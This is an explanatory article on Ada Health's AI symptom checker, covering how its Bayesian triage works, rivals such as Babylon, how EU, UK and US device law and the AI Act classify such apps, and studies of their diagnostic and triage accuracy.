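# Ada Health and the regulation of AI symptom checkers

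## Ada Health, its competitors and how a symptom checker works

Ada Health is a Berlin company that makes a symptom checker, which is software that asks lay users about their symptoms and returns possible causes, advice on urgency, or both. Someone with a headache or a rash opens a free app, answers a series of questions, and gets a short list of conditions and advice on how soon to seek care. Triage means sorting people by urgency, from self-care up to an ambulance. A triage error is called undertriage when the advice is less urgent than the case requires and overtriage when it is more urgent.

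Martin Hirsch, Claire Novorol and Daniel Nathrath founded Ada Health in 2011 to help doctors rather than patients, according to the company's *Does Ada provide special services for doctors or medical professionals?*. The original aim was to diagnose rare diseases. *Can a decision support system accelerate rare disease diagnosis?* (Ronicke, Hirsch and colleagues, 2019) reports that there are about 7,000 rare diseases, more than any doctor can know, and that patients wait six years on average for the right diagnosis. In 2016 Ada released an app for patients, which became the company's business. The doctors' version, Ada DX, was still a research prototype in 2019.

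It is hard to establish how many people use the app, because the only figures here are Ada Health's own and they differ. Ada Health (2026) reported more than 50 million assessments in April 2026, while three weeks earlier Ada Health (2026) had reported more than 40 million. A counter on the company's website shows 34.6 million assessments and 14.1 million users. These figures give little more than an order of magnitude. Ada also sells its assessment, which is a medical device under EU law, to hospitals and insurers. CUF, a Portuguese hospital group, has put it in its patient app, next to the button for booking an appointment. Another product, Patient Finder, helps life-sciences companies identify people with undiagnosed conditions, according to the conference organiser WBR.

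### From answers to probabilities

Miller, Gilbert and colleagues, most of whom worked for Ada, give the fullest public account of its method in *Patients’ Utilization and Perception of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Symptom Assessment* (2020). Doctors first build a knowledge base. For each disease, they record the symptoms and findings that the medical literature links to it. They also use epidemiological data on how common the disease is to set its starting probability, before the user answers any questions. The knowledge base covers all common conditions and several hundred rare ones. These records form a Bayesian network, which links diseases to symptoms and uses probabilities to represent the strength of each link.

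The user then enters basic facts (age, sex, whether they smoke or have diabetes) and the symptom that troubles them most. After every answer the program recalculates the probability of each disease and picks the next question. At the end it lists one to five possible conditions and gives a level of urgency.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose that only two conditions can explain a complaint, and that 90% of the people who have the complaint have condition A and 10% have condition B. The program asks about a further symptom, which occurs in 5% of people with A and 80% of people with B. Now take 1,000 people with the complaint. Of the 900 with A, 45 have the symptom. Of the 100 with B, 80 have it. So 125 people answer yes, and 80 of them have B:

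P(B given yes) = (0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.64

A "yes" raises the probability of B from 10% to 64%. The probability stays below 80% because A is so much more common than B that even the unusual cases of A with this symptom add up. A "no" lowers the probability of B to 2.3%, since only 20 of the 875 people without the symptom have it.

The program uses the same arithmetic to choose its questions. Asking about a symptom that is equally common in A and B would be useless, because either answer would leave the odds at 90 to 10. Miller and colleagues write that Ada chooses its questions by information-theoretic methods. Such methods usually measure uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when one cause is certain and, with two possible causes, reaches one bit when they are equally likely. In the example, entropy starts at 0.47 bits. A "yes" raises it to 0.94, because 64 to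 36 is closer to even than 90 to 10. A "no", which is seven times as likely, lowers it to 0.16. The question is worth asking because it reduces entropy to 0.26 bits on average.

Real networks are far larger and have to be simplified. If twenty diseases can each cause a fever, a complete table needs a separate probability for every combination of them, which is more than a million entries. Babylon, Ada's best-known rival, assumed that each disease produces its symptoms independently of the others, which cut the table to about one number per disease. *A Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Doctors* (Baker, Perov and colleagues, 2020) explains this assumption. Because of it, the model can be wrong about people who have two illnesses that interact.

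Starting probabilities also make it hard to identify the rare diseases Ada set out to find, because a rare disease almost never ranks as the most probable cause, however well it matches the symptoms. Ada DX therefore gave doctors two lists, one ranked by probability and one by how well the symptoms fit each disease, regardless of how common it is.

Ada tests its system on several thousand internal cases. It also tests each update on hundreds more that outside doctors have written, and it keeps those cases secret from the doctors who maintain the knowledge base.

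### Why urgency cannot follow the likeliest cause

Before the extra question, A had a probability of 90%. If A is a passing infection and B is a blood clot in the lung, a program that based its advice on the most likely cause would tell everyone to stay at home. That advice would be right for nine people in ten, but some of the others would die.

Baker and colleagues describe how Babylon dealt with this. For each piece of advice it could give, the program multiplies the probability of every possible disease by the harm the advice would do to a person who had it. It adds up the results, then adds a fixed penalty for the advice itself, which is larger for more urgent advice. The program then gives the advice with the lowest total.

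In an invented example, staying at home does 100 units of harm to a person with B and none to a person with A. An urgent appointment prevents that harm, but its own burden is equivalent to 5 units. If the probability of B is 10%, the expected harm is 10 units for staying at home and 5 for the appointment, so the program recommends the appointment even though A is nine times as likely. If the user then reports that the extra symptom is absent, the probability of B falls to 2.3%, the expected harm of staying at home falls to 2.3 units, and the program recommends staying at home.

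The cost of 5 sets the dividing line at a 5% chance of B. Without some such cost, nothing would stop the program from sending everyone to the emergency department. Babylon derived its costs from simulated and real clinical cases, but choosing any value means deciding how many needless appointments are acceptable to avoid one missed clot. The maker of a symptom checker makes that decision in advance for every user, rather than patient by patient as a doctor does.

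Certain combinations of "red-flag" symptoms triggered a fixed recommendation from Babylon's symptom checker, whatever probabilities it had calculated. Ada also has to get from a list of possible causes to a level of urgency, but its published accounts describe how it finds the causes in much more detail than how it decides the urgency.

### Chatbots built on language models

Since 2022 many people have taken their symptoms to ChatGPT and similar chatbots instead. These run on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to produce a plausible continuation of whatever the user writes. Users can describe a problem in their own words and ask any question. But no doctor has entered figures for how often each disease causes each symptom, so nobody can look up a figure and correct it. Unlike Ada's program, a language model can name diseases that doctors haven't modelled, which helps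 with unusual cases but also means its answers can be made up.

*Chatbot versagt im Lotsendienst* (Kopka, 2026), an article for the magazine of the German health insurer AOK, reports that language models almost always advised people to see a doctor. Ada, which competes with the chatbots, stresses the opposite fault, citing research in which they undertriaged emergencies. Both can be true, because advice to see a doctor is overly cautious for a cold but not urgent enough for a heart attack.

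The two methods are also merging. In March 2026 a European patent took effect for an Ada system in which a language model records the user's own description and gives a second opinion on the causes, while the final decision still comes from the probability engine. Ada says the combination improves relative accuracy by more than 7%. Among chatbot makers, OpenAI has launched ChatGPT Health, which connects to users' medical records, according to CAP Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude for Healthcare*. Classic symptom checkers mostly work without those records.

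### Babylon

Babylon began in London in 2013 as a service for online consultations with doctors and added a symptom chatbot in 2016, according to *Evaluation of Four Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Self-Diagnosis Apps on Three Diagnoses*. By the autumn of 2018 it was claiming 1.4 million British users, the health secretary Matt Hancock among them. The National Health Service had given it a trial, yet its AI was unregulated apart from self-regulation, wrote Forsdick (2018), in *Could an app replace your GP?*

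That June, Babylon had made the claim people still remember it for. At an event streamed from the Royal College of Physicians, it announced that its software had scored 81% on questions from the exam that trainee general practitioners (GPs) must pass, against an average pass mark of 72%. Its founder, Ali Parsa, called the results "phenomenal" in Digital Health News' *Babylon Health says AI abilities ‘on par with human doctors’* (2018). The Royal College of General Practitioners, which sets the exam, called the comparison "dubious". It told Pulse, a magazine for GPs, that Babylon had used revision questions, which do not necessarily match the range or standard of the real paper. In a statement reported by MobiHealthNews, Mobasher Butt of Babylon replied that the questions had exactly the exam's format, that the pass mark was the college's own, and that the company had never said an app could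 do a GP's job. The college had the stronger case, because even on the real paper a pass mark is the least a new GP must score, so beating it does not show that software matches a typical GP.

Babylon also released more serious evidence in *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors* (Razzaki, Baker and colleagues, 2018). Its software and seven GPs interviewed the same mock patients, whose cases came from 100 clinical vignettes (written cases with an agreed correct answer). The software's list included the right condition in 80% of cases, against 84% for the average doctor, and a judge rated its triage safe in 97%, against 93% for the doctors. Fraser, Coiera and Wong replied in The Lancet that November with *Safety of patient-facing digital symptom checkers* (2018).

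The study's methods section gives several reasons to doubt its results. GPs played the patients, and a GP knows which details matter and what to call them. Every case came from the conditions the software covered, which excluded skin problems, pregnancy and children. One doctor named the right condition in only 64% of cases, and without that doctor the doctors' average would have been higher, at 87%. Babylon had not yet released the version tested, so the results did not describe the app people were using that summer.

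Meanwhile David Watkins, a London cancer specialist, was posting videos of Babylon's live app on Twitter under the name Dr Murphy. Some showed it failing to mention a possible heart attack when a user reported chest pain. When Watkins revealed his identity in February 2020, Babylon called him a troll. It said he had run about 2,400 tests and its own clinicians had found genuine errors in 20. That is a low rate, but the product was already on the market, and an outsider had found the errors in his spare time. In December 2020 the British device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, wrote to Watkins that it shared his concerns, but the app stayed available.

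Babylon collapsed for financial reasons. It listed in New York in 2021 at a value of about $4.2 billion but kept making heavy losses. In August 2023 its American business shut down, and its British business went into administration, a form of insolvency, and passed to the company eMed. By then, no regulator had ever ruled on whether the symptom checker was safe enough to sell.

### Buoy and Your.MD

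Buoy Health, the American company in the group, started in Boston in 2014 out of Harvard's startup incubator. Its free chatbot asked about symptoms and suggested where to go for care. It also sold the service to employers and insurers, who in the United States often pay when someone goes to an emergency room needlessly.

Your.MD, founded in Oslo in 2013 and later based in London, now trades as Healthily. It too offers a chatbot and presents the result as health information and help with self-care. In 2018 it brought in BMJ Best Practice, a reference service for doctors, to check its medical content. The consumer-goods company Reckitt Benckiser invested in it the following year.

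### Why these firms became test cases

Software has helped doctors with diagnosis for decades, and doctors can ignore its bad suggestions. Ada and its competitors give suggestions directly to patients, without a doctor to check them. *Evaluation of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy and Usability of a Symptom Checker* (Fraser, Cohan and colleagues, 2022) compares using such an app at home to ringing an urgent-care helpline, except that the app has no patient record and nobody helps the user through the questions. The paper also cites a Californian health system where clinicians judged that 29% of the assessments came from high-urgency patients.

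Scale also matters, because a wrong number in a knowledge base can affect every user with that symptom until someone notices, while a careless doctor harms only their own patients. David Wong, who wrote the Lancet reply with two others, said in Undark's *Medical Advice From a Bot* that developers can launch and alter such tools very quickly, but that the potential effects are huge. Zawati and Lang (2024) chose Babylon and Ada for their legal analysis in *Does an App a Day Keep the Doctor Away?* partly because both were well known.

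Under European law, a medical device is a product, including software, that its manufacturer intends for a medical purpose such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. The CE mark is the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets the applicable EU rules. A notified body is an independent organisation that checks devices above the lowest risk class before they go on sale. Whether a product is a medical device depends on what its manufacturer intends, so manufacturers choose their words carefully. For example, Razzaki and colleagues used "diagnosis" in the title of their study but stated in a footnote that Babylon's chatbot does not provide a diagnosis.

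## Deciding whether a symptom checker is a medical device, and how risky

Ada describes its app just as carefully. In June 2024 it made a submission to the German government through the Spitzenverband Digitale Gesundheitsversorgung, an association of digital-health companies. The submission sets out the app's intended purpose, the use a manufacturer states for its product. It first describes the app as offering "personal health insights and guidance", a phrase broad enough to describe a step counter too. The next sentence specifies that users get a list of possible conditions, an estimated likelihood for each, and "navigation to the appropriate level of care".

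That sentence makes the app a medical device. The EU definition covers software that its maker intends for diagnosis, prediction or prognosis, and estimating how likely someone is to have pneumonia is part of diagnosing it. The definition doesn't require a final diagnosis, so the app still qualifies even though Ada says it doesn't give one. Under the Medical Device Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2017/745, or MDR), the label, instructions and advertising together determine the intended purpose. A company that calls its app a wellness product in the manual but a pocket doctor in its advertisements has stated a medical purpose.

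### General chatbots

Under this test, ChatGPT and similar chatbots can stay outside device law however many people ask them about symptoms, because people also use them for tasks such as writing emails and planning holidays, and their makers state no medical purpose. This is so even though someone with chest pain can get much the same kind of answer from a chatbot as from Ada. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it stated that the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

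One objection to a rule based on the maker's intended purpose is that a wrong answer does the same harm whatever the maker intended. The rule also gives companies a reason to be vague, since a company that builds a product for medical use and says so has to meet device law, while one that disclaims that use may not have to. The defence is that a test based on how people use a product would turn search engines and encyclopaedias into medical devices, because people look up symptoms there too.

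That defence works for a chatbot that answers health questions among thousands of other questions. It is much weaker for a product with "health" in its name that connects to users' medical records, because names and advertising count towards the intended purpose. A disclaimer from OpenAI shouldn't exempt such a product, since Ada's app is a medical device even though Ada tells users it is not a diagnostic tool.

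### Rule 11

The MDR has four risk classes, from I (low risk) through IIa and IIb to III (high risk), and Rule 11 determines which one software belongs in. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy for device makers, quotes the rule and lists many complaints about it. Software is in class IIa if it provides "information which is used to take decisions with diagnosis or therapeutic purposes". It is in IIb if those decisions may cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and in III if they may cause death or an irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors the body has separate provisions, and all other software is in class I.

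Ada's app is at least class IIa because users rely on its list when deciding whether to see a doctor. Ada notes that doctors may consider the results too. Very little medical device software stays in class I under this wording, because most of the purposes that make software a medical device also put it in a higher class. One of the few class I examples the Johner Institute has found is a training app that recommends workouts to prevent illness.

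The upper limit is harder to determine. If the app tells someone with a blood clot in the lung to stay at home, that person may die, so a literal reading of Rule 11 puts the app in class III. But almost any diagnostic software could contribute to a death in the worst case. The Johner Institute objects that Rule 11 is based only on how severe a harm is, while risk also depends on how likely it is.

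Guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group, which brings together the national authorities, softens the rule. It borrows a grid from an international forum of regulators and sorts software by how serious the patient's condition is and how much the output matters to the decision:

| Role of the software | Non-serious condition | Serious condition | Critical condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informs clinical management | IIa | IIa | IIa |
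| Drives clinical management | IIa | IIa | IIb |
| Treats or diagnoses | IIa | IIb | III |

The grid dates from 2019, and the European Commission's *Update MDCG 2019-11 rev.1* (2025) announced a revision of the whole guidance. The grid lists triage under driving clinical management, which puts Ada in class IIa for serious conditions and class IIb for critical (life-threatening) ones. Ada covers both, since its submission sets no limit on the conditions the app deals with.

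The best argument for Class IIa is that Ada tells people not to use the app in an emergency. The app also interrupts the assessment if the answers suggest a heart attack, although the user can choose to continue. But people with a clot in the lung often don't know they are in an emergency, and telling them so is among the most useful things a symptom checker can do. If warning them is part of the app's purpose, Class IIb fits better.

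### What changes between class I and class IIa

A class I manufacturer compiles its own evidence and declares that the product meets the rules, and no outside body checks the declaration before the product goes on sale. In class IIa, a notified body must audit the company's quality management system (its procedures for designing, testing and correcting the product) and review the technical documentation, including the clinical evidence. The Johner Institute says this multiplies costs and affects small app developers and university spin-offs most.

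Ada went through this early, announcing a class IIa certificate on 15 December 2022 for Ada Assess, the version it sells to hospitals and insurers (Ada Health, 2022). The notified body, a German testing company called TÜV SÜD, examined Ada's documentation, studies and evidence of clinical benefit. According to Ada Health, the certificate covers the questions, the list of causes, the triage, and the software that passes reports to Ada's clients. Ada Health didn't explain in the announcement why the product belongs in IIa rather than IIb. The free consumer app moved up from class I later and was in IIa by 6 June 2024, when Ada gave the app's class in a submission.

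A notified body reads the manufacturer's studies and doesn't run its own, so its certificate is only as reliable as those studies. But unlike an outside critic such as David Watkins, it sees the manufacturer's internal documents and can suspend or withdraw the certificate.

Some symptom checkers don't need this check yet, because the EU has repeatedly extended the deadline for older products to comply with the MDR, which took effect in May 2021. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the last extensions run out at the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the risk class and on certain conditions.

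### Britain and the United States

An appendix to the UK government's *Medical device stand-alone software including apps* puts symptom checkers in class I unless they "allow direct diagnosis", in which case they are in class IIa. Software allows direct diagnosis if it provides a diagnosis by itself, if it supplies the decisive information for one, or if its maker claims that it can perform or support a clinician's diagnostic work, as Babylon did when it compared its software with doctors. For software aimed at lay users, even an indicative diagnosis may be enough. Ada's ranked list looks very much like an indicative diagnosis, so the British rule could well lead to IIa too, but it leaves a manufacturer more room to argue.

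Under the same appendix, an app that only directs people to a GP or an emergency department is unlikely to be a device. An app that lists every matching condition in alphabetical order is also probably not a device, but one that ranks them by likelihood may be. This gets the risks backwards, because a person with a clot in the lung may die if told to stay at home, which is a greater danger than seeing a badly ordered list.

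The difference matters little for Ada at the moment because Great Britain accepts CE-marked devices until June 2030, according to the UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023*. Northern Ireland applies the MDR.

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded decision-support software from the definition of a device if it advises health professionals and lets them review the basis of its advice for themselves. An app like Ada's advises patients, so it can still be a device. But the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't enforce the device rules against many apps that it considers low-risk. Under its 2022 policy on mobile medical apps, these include apps that use a checklist of common symptoms to list possible conditions and advise users when to see a provider. American law is therefore stricter than British law about what counts as a device, but its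 enforcement is probably the most lenient of the three.

### The AI Act

A symptom checker's class also determines its status under the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. An AI system that is itself a medical device is high-risk under the Act if device law requires an outside body to assess it. A class IIa symptom checker is therefore high-risk, while one in class I generally isn't.

Ada's program very probably counts as an AI system under the Act, even though Ada's doctors write its knowledge base by hand. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. Its recitals include systems that reason from knowledge people have encoded, but exclude those that only carry out rules people wrote. Ada's doctors record how often a disease causes a symptom, and the program calculates the answer for a particular set of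 symptoms. Ada itself calls the app an AI system in its submission. A simple list of red-flag symptoms, each with fixed advice, probably wouldn't count.

The Act also treats certain uses as high-risk whatever the device class, including "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". Ada's consumer app probably falls outside this entry, because it tells people to call the emergency services instead. A hospital that used the same questions to decide whom its emergency department sees first would struggle to argue that the entry didn't apply.

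The maker of a high-risk system has to manage its risks throughout its life, check its data, and keep technical documentation and logs. It also has to give clear instructions, design the system so that people can oversee it, and monitor it once it is on sale. Ada made three complaints about these duties in 2024:

- **Data.** Ada argued that many of the duties, such as those on training data, suit machine learning better than a medical device that stays fixed once released. The Act partly answers this, because for systems that don't learn from data it applies the data rules only to the test data.
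- **Human oversight.** Ada asked whether someone must oversee each use of the app or only the system in general. The associations' covering letter adds that a mobile app typically has no interface through which an expert could step in. This is a real gap in the Act. When a patient uses Ada alone at home, the only person there to oversee it is the patient.
- **Duplication.** Ada already monitors the app under device law and wanted confirmation that this is enough. It also asked that a product which has passed an outside assessment should automatically satisfy the provision on oversight measures.

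The last request goes too far. A medical device is high-risk under the main test only if it needs an outside assessment, so Ada's reading would exempt almost every device the provision covers.

None of these duties applies to devices yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2027, according to the trade site MedDeviceGuide, but an amendment has moved the date to 2 August 2028. The law firm Cuatrecasas summarises the changes in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). For the uses on the separate list, including emergency triage, the duties start earlier, on 2 December 2027. Systems already on sale before the relevant date can stay on sale without meeting the duties unless their design changes significantly. That could exempt Ada's present app, but the full duties would probably apply if Ada rebuilt it around a language model after August 2028.

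The device industry had wanted more than a delay. The lobby group MedTech Europe complained in its newsletter *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that industrial AI had won an exemption and medical devices had not. In the final text, only machinery moved to the part of the Act where most duties no longer apply directly. As a compromise, the Commission can limit the Act's duties where device law already gives equivalent protection, according to *Radical simplification of the MDR and IVDR*, a briefing by the law firm Gleiss Lutz.

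### The proposal to make class I the starting point

On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed to rewrite Rule 11. Software for diagnosis, treatment and similar purposes would be in class I "unless the output is intended for a disease or condition" in one of these situations:

- Class III: "in a critical situation with a risk of causing death" or irreversible harm to health.
- Class IIb: in a serious situation with a risk of serious deterioration or surgery, or where the output drives clinical management in a critical situation.
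- Class IIa: "in a non-serious situation", or where the output drives clinical management in a serious situation or informs it in a critical or serious one.

Ada would stay in class IIa because it triages people with serious conditions. The argument that it belongs in IIb because it also triages people with critical conditions would be as strong as before. Hardly any other software would change class either. Every situation is critical, serious or non-serious, and the exceptions cover all three, so no obvious candidates remain for class I.

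GAIA AG's *Urgent technical adjustment to MDR Annex VIII, Rule 11* (2026), a letter from a Hamburg maker of digital therapies to the German health ministry, makes this point with a table. Its classes under the proposal match those in the guidance's existing grid in every cell. Gleiss Lutz reads the text similarly, and AESGP (2026), which represents makers of self-care products, fears that the wording could make class I unattainable.

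The Commission's summary of the proposal, however, lists software among the products that would move to a lower class, and the British government's memorandum repeats this. Authorities could reach that result by reading "in a non-serious situation" as covering only software that treats or diagnoses, but the text doesn't say so. GAIA wants to add that limit to the text. Its version would allow class I for three of the nine cells, namely software that informs decisions about serious conditions and software that drives or informs decisions about non-serious ones. Ada would still be in class IIa because it triages serious conditions, but an app limited to minor complaints such as hay fever could qualify for class I.

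COCIR, another industry association, finds the distinction between driving and informing decisions too open to interpretation. Its *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* proposes replacing it with a test of whether a health professional oversees the software. That test would probably count against an app that patients use alone.

Other parts of the proposal would help Ada more. Certificates now last five years at most, so Ada's first one expires by December 2027. Under the proposal, certificates would normally have no end date, and notified bodies would review them periodically instead. Ada could also agree a plan for future updates with its notified body, then make those changes without announcing each one. The proposal would also move medical devices to the same part of the AI Act as machinery. Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments,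 rejected that move when they amended the Act in 2026, but the law firm Taylor Wessing expects the MDR revision to be the main forum for settling how the two laws fit together.

The main arguments for loosening the rules are cost and delay. The Commission's evaluation found that the MDR had made devices safer, but often at disproportionate expense, and that some innovative and niche products had become harder to get. The Commission estimates that its whole package of changes, which covers far more than software, would save over €3 billion a year. The Johner Institute adds that patients can also die because a useful device never reached the market.

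The Commission did not carry out a formal impact assessment because it considered the changes targeted and urgent. Of the 427 responses to its call for evidence, 260 came from companies and business associations and one came from a consumer organisation. According to the British memorandum, lower classes mean less oversight. Software placed in class I would also generally escape the AI Act's high-risk duties.

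The complaint about overclassification is fair for an app that handles only minor ailments, but weak for a general symptom checker, which someone having a heart attack will eventually use.

Parliament's public health committee has approved its own version, which keeps most of the Commission's text, according to *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* reported on 25 November 2026 that Parliament would vote in December. Parliament and the Council must then agree on a common text, which the Commission expected them to adopt in the second quarter of 2027. The present Rule 11 remains in effect until a new law applies.

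## Judging the evidence that the advice is accurate and safe

EU guidance from 2020 describes the clinical evidence the MDR requires for software of any risk class. The medical literature must support the link between the software's output and the condition (valid clinical association). The software must process its inputs correctly and reliably (technical performance), and its output must be right for the people and setting it is intended for (clinical performance).

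Ada's knowledge base draws on the medical literature, and its internal test cases show whether an update has broken anything. Clinical performance is much harder to demonstrate, because Ada's intended users are lay people who describe their own symptoms, usually alone at home.

The MDR sets no minimum accuracy. The manufacturer decides how much evidence its product needs and must justify that decision. The manufacturer of a class IIa device often doesn't need to run its own clinical trial. Once the product is on sale, the manufacturer must keep collecting data on how it performs and, for a class IIa device, update its safety report at least every two years.

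### Ada's test with written cases

Much of the published evidence comes from clinical vignettes, which are cheap and let researchers give every app the same patient. The best-known comparison of Ada with its rivals is Ada's own. Gilbert, Mehl and colleagues (2020), in *How accurate are digital symptom assessment apps for suggesting conditions*, put 200 primary-care cases to seven British GPs and to eight apps, in the versions available in late 2019. These are the results for the GPs and four of the apps:

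| | Cases with any suggested condition | Right condition in the top three | "Safe" urgency advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 99.0% | 70.5% | 97.0% |
| Babylon | 51.5% | 32.0% | 95.1% |
| Buoy | 88.5% | 43.0% | 80.0% |
| Your.MD | 64.5% | 23.5% | 92.6% |
| GPs (average) | not applicable | 82.1% | 97.0% |

The figures for suggesting the right condition count cases with no suggestion as failures, while the safety figures leave out cases with no advice. Counting missing suggestions as failures lowers Babylon's figure most, since it suggested conditions in only about half the cases. When it did, it was right about 62% of the time, compared with 71% for Ada.

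Ada's tie with the GPs on safety depends on a generous definition of safe advice. The scale had six levels: ambulance, emergency department, GP within four hours, GP the same day, non-urgent GP appointment, and care at home. Advice counted as safe if it was at the right level, more urgent, or one level less urgent. Sending someone who needed the emergency department to a GP within four hours therefore counted as safe, and an app that told everyone to call an ambulance would have scored 100%. The GPs chose the exact level much more often than the apps did, and Babylon came closest to them, according to MedCity News.

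Ada Health paid for the study, and 16 of the 17 authors listed the company as their affiliation. Two of the three doctors who wrote the cases were Ada employees, and four of the seven GPs had worked for Ada's telehealth service. But outside doctors settled the correct answers, and others judged whether each suggestion matched without knowing which app or GP had made it. About a third of the cases came from calls to a British nurse helpline. These safeguards make crude favouritism unlikely, but doctors who know Ada well may still write the kind of case it handles well.

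A bigger limitation is that eight doctors typed the cases into the apps. None of them had ever worked for Ada. Gilbert and colleagues chose professionals because lay people are worse at entering symptoms they have never had. This is a sensible way to compare apps, but it leaves out the apps' intended users.

Independent tests have supported Ada's high ranking more than they have supported vignettes as a test method. Ceney and others, who had no ties to Ada, tested 12 symptom checkers, and Ada did well. On average, the checkers listed the right condition among their top five in 51% of cases, with a range from 22% to 84%.

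Researchers at Imperial College London set out to measure the accuracy of symptom checkers and came to doubt the method, which tests the apps on written patient cases called clinical vignettes. *What is the suitability of clinical vignettes in benchmarking the performance* (2022) reports that when different people entered the same case, their triage results agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.48 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The working-paper version lists 139 cases from the Royal College of General Practitioners, tried on Ada, Babylon and Healthily. The apps' scores also rose significantly when the researchers used a revised set of correct answers. An app's score therefore depends partly on who enters the cases and who decides the correct answers. "The current use of vignettes isn't serving the industry or the consumer," said El-Osta, one of the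 researchers, in Imperial College London's *Study calls for improved methods of testing AI symptom checkers*.

Ada's study describes the market in 2019. Since then, Babylon has collapsed, Your.MD has changed its name, and Ada has kept updating its app. But the study's generous definition of safety still affects how people read the field. *The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools* (Wallace, Chan and colleagues, 2022) reviewed ten studies covering 48 symptom checkers. The first suggested diagnosis was right in 19% to 37.9% of cases, and triage was right in 48.8% to 90.1%. The 90.1% is the average "safe" rate from Ada's study, and without that study the highest triage figure would be 66.7%.

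Wallace and colleagues concluded that relying on symptom checkers could endanger patients. They called for large studies with real-world data and an urgent assessment of how these tools are regulated. Most of the studies they reviewed had an unclear or high risk of bias, so the exact percentages are doubtful and the case for better studies is stronger.

### Patients who enter their own symptoms

A large test of Ada with real patients took place in the emergency department of Erlangen University Hospital in 2021. It is described in Knitza, Hasanaj and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Two Symptom Checkers (Ada and Symptoma) in the Emergency Department*. Each patient used both apps, in random order, and neither the patients nor the staff treating them saw the results. Doctors who didn't know which app had produced a list then compared it with the diagnosis the patient eventually left hospital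 with. Neither manufacturer was involved. The results for 437 patients were:

| | Ada | Symptoma |
|---|---|---|
| Same diagnosis, ranked first | 14% | 4% |
| Same diagnosis, in the top five | 27% | 13% |
| Same or plausible diagnosis, ranked first | 58% | 38% |
| Same or plausible diagnosis, in the top five | 75% | 64% |
| Missed a potentially life-threatening condition | 13% | 14% |

The 14% figure understates Ada's accuracy. The hospital's doctors had blood tests and scans, which no app has. In about a third of patients, the final diagnosis was only a symptom, such as "chest pain", or a note that the doctors had ruled something out, and an app that lists diseases can hardly match that. The 58% figure is fairer, although whether a diagnosis is "plausible" is a matter of opinion and the raters agreed only moderately about it.

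The triage results are more worrying. Ada's advice matched the doctors' view in 34% of patients, was too urgent in 53% and was not urgent enough in 13%. Among the 117 emergencies, Ada recognised 86 and gave the other 31 (26%) advice that was not urgent enough. It also recognised none of the 15 patients who could have looked after themselves.

The emergency department was a hard place to test the app, which tells people not to use it in an emergency. Doctors also decided the correct urgency afterwards, when they had information that nobody could have had at the start. On the other hand, about a quarter of the patients asked staff for help with the app, which people using it at home can't do.

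The probabilities were also misleading, because a user couldn't rely on them to tell a good suggestion from a bad one. When Ada's first suggestion was the right diagnosis, Ada gave it a probability of 51% on average, compared with 40% when the suggestion was clearly different from the right diagnosis. Symptoma gave higher probabilities when it was wrong (79%) than when it was right (75%).

Probabilities are well calibrated if suggestions with a stated probability of 40% are right about 40% of the time. Across all patients, Ada's first suggestion had an average stated probability of about 42%. It was right 14% of the time if only the same diagnosis counts, which makes 42% far too high, and 58% of the time if plausible diagnoses also count, which makes 42% too low. A manufacturer that claims good calibration therefore has to say what it counted as right.

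Other hospital studies are consistent with these findings. Knitza and colleagues cite a study of patients with abdominal pain in which Ada's top five suggestions included the final diagnosis in 52% of cases, compared with 81% for the emergency doctors. They also cite one that found a lower undertriage rate of 9%. Several of its authors had worked on Ada's vignette study.

A small American study helps explain why the apps fall so far behind doctors. Fraser and colleagues had 40 emergency patients use Ada, then showed three independent doctors only what the patients had entered. The doctors' top three suggestions included a final diagnosis in 69% of cases, compared with 63% for Ada's. With 30 usable cases, the difference could easily be due to chance. Much of a doctor's usual advantage seems to come from examining and testing the patient, and a better algorithm can't make up for that. Good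 reasoning from incomplete answers can still produce dangerous advice, and at least two of the three doctors rated Ada's triage as unsafe in 14% of cases.

The answers entered into Ada are also less reliable when they come from patients. A vignette comes with the relevant facts already picked out, whereas a real patient has to decide which symptom is the main one and whether tightness in the chest counts as pain. *Diagnostic Performance of an App-Based Symptom Checker in Mental Disorders* (Hennemann, Kuhn and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment in which psychotherapists and lay people entered the same written cases into Ada. Its first suggestion was right in 79% of the cases therapists entered and 63% of those lay people entered. In the paper's own study, 49 psychotherapy patients described their own symptoms, and the first suggestion was right for 51% of them. That figure comes from different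 cases, so the drop from 63% to 51% is weak evidence by itself. The gap between therapists and lay people is stronger evidence because both groups entered the same cases.

People may also tell software less than they would tell a doctor. DocCheck's *Vertrauen an der falschen Stelle* reports an experiment in which 500 people described a headache or flu in writing, half of them believing a doctor would read the text. Those who expected a chatbot to read it left out important information.

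### Newer tests of chatbots, and differences by sex

In 2026 Stiftung Warentest, a German consumer-testing foundation, tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Meta AI and DeepSeek on five conditions: a slipped disc, angina, depression, a bladder infection and restless legs syndrome. ChatGPT came first, followed by Claude and DeepSeek, according to Kurier's *ChatGPT als Arzt?* (2026). ChatGPT recognised all five conditions and gave suitable advice. The test didn't include Ada. Gunnar Schwan, who led the test, recommended symptom checkers as better for data protection and said they had suggested good provisional diagnoses in the foundation's 2025 test.

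With only five cases, a chatbot that is right 60% of the time would get them all right in about one test out of 13. And since seeing a doctor is reasonable for all five conditions, a chatbot that sends everyone to the doctor would do well.

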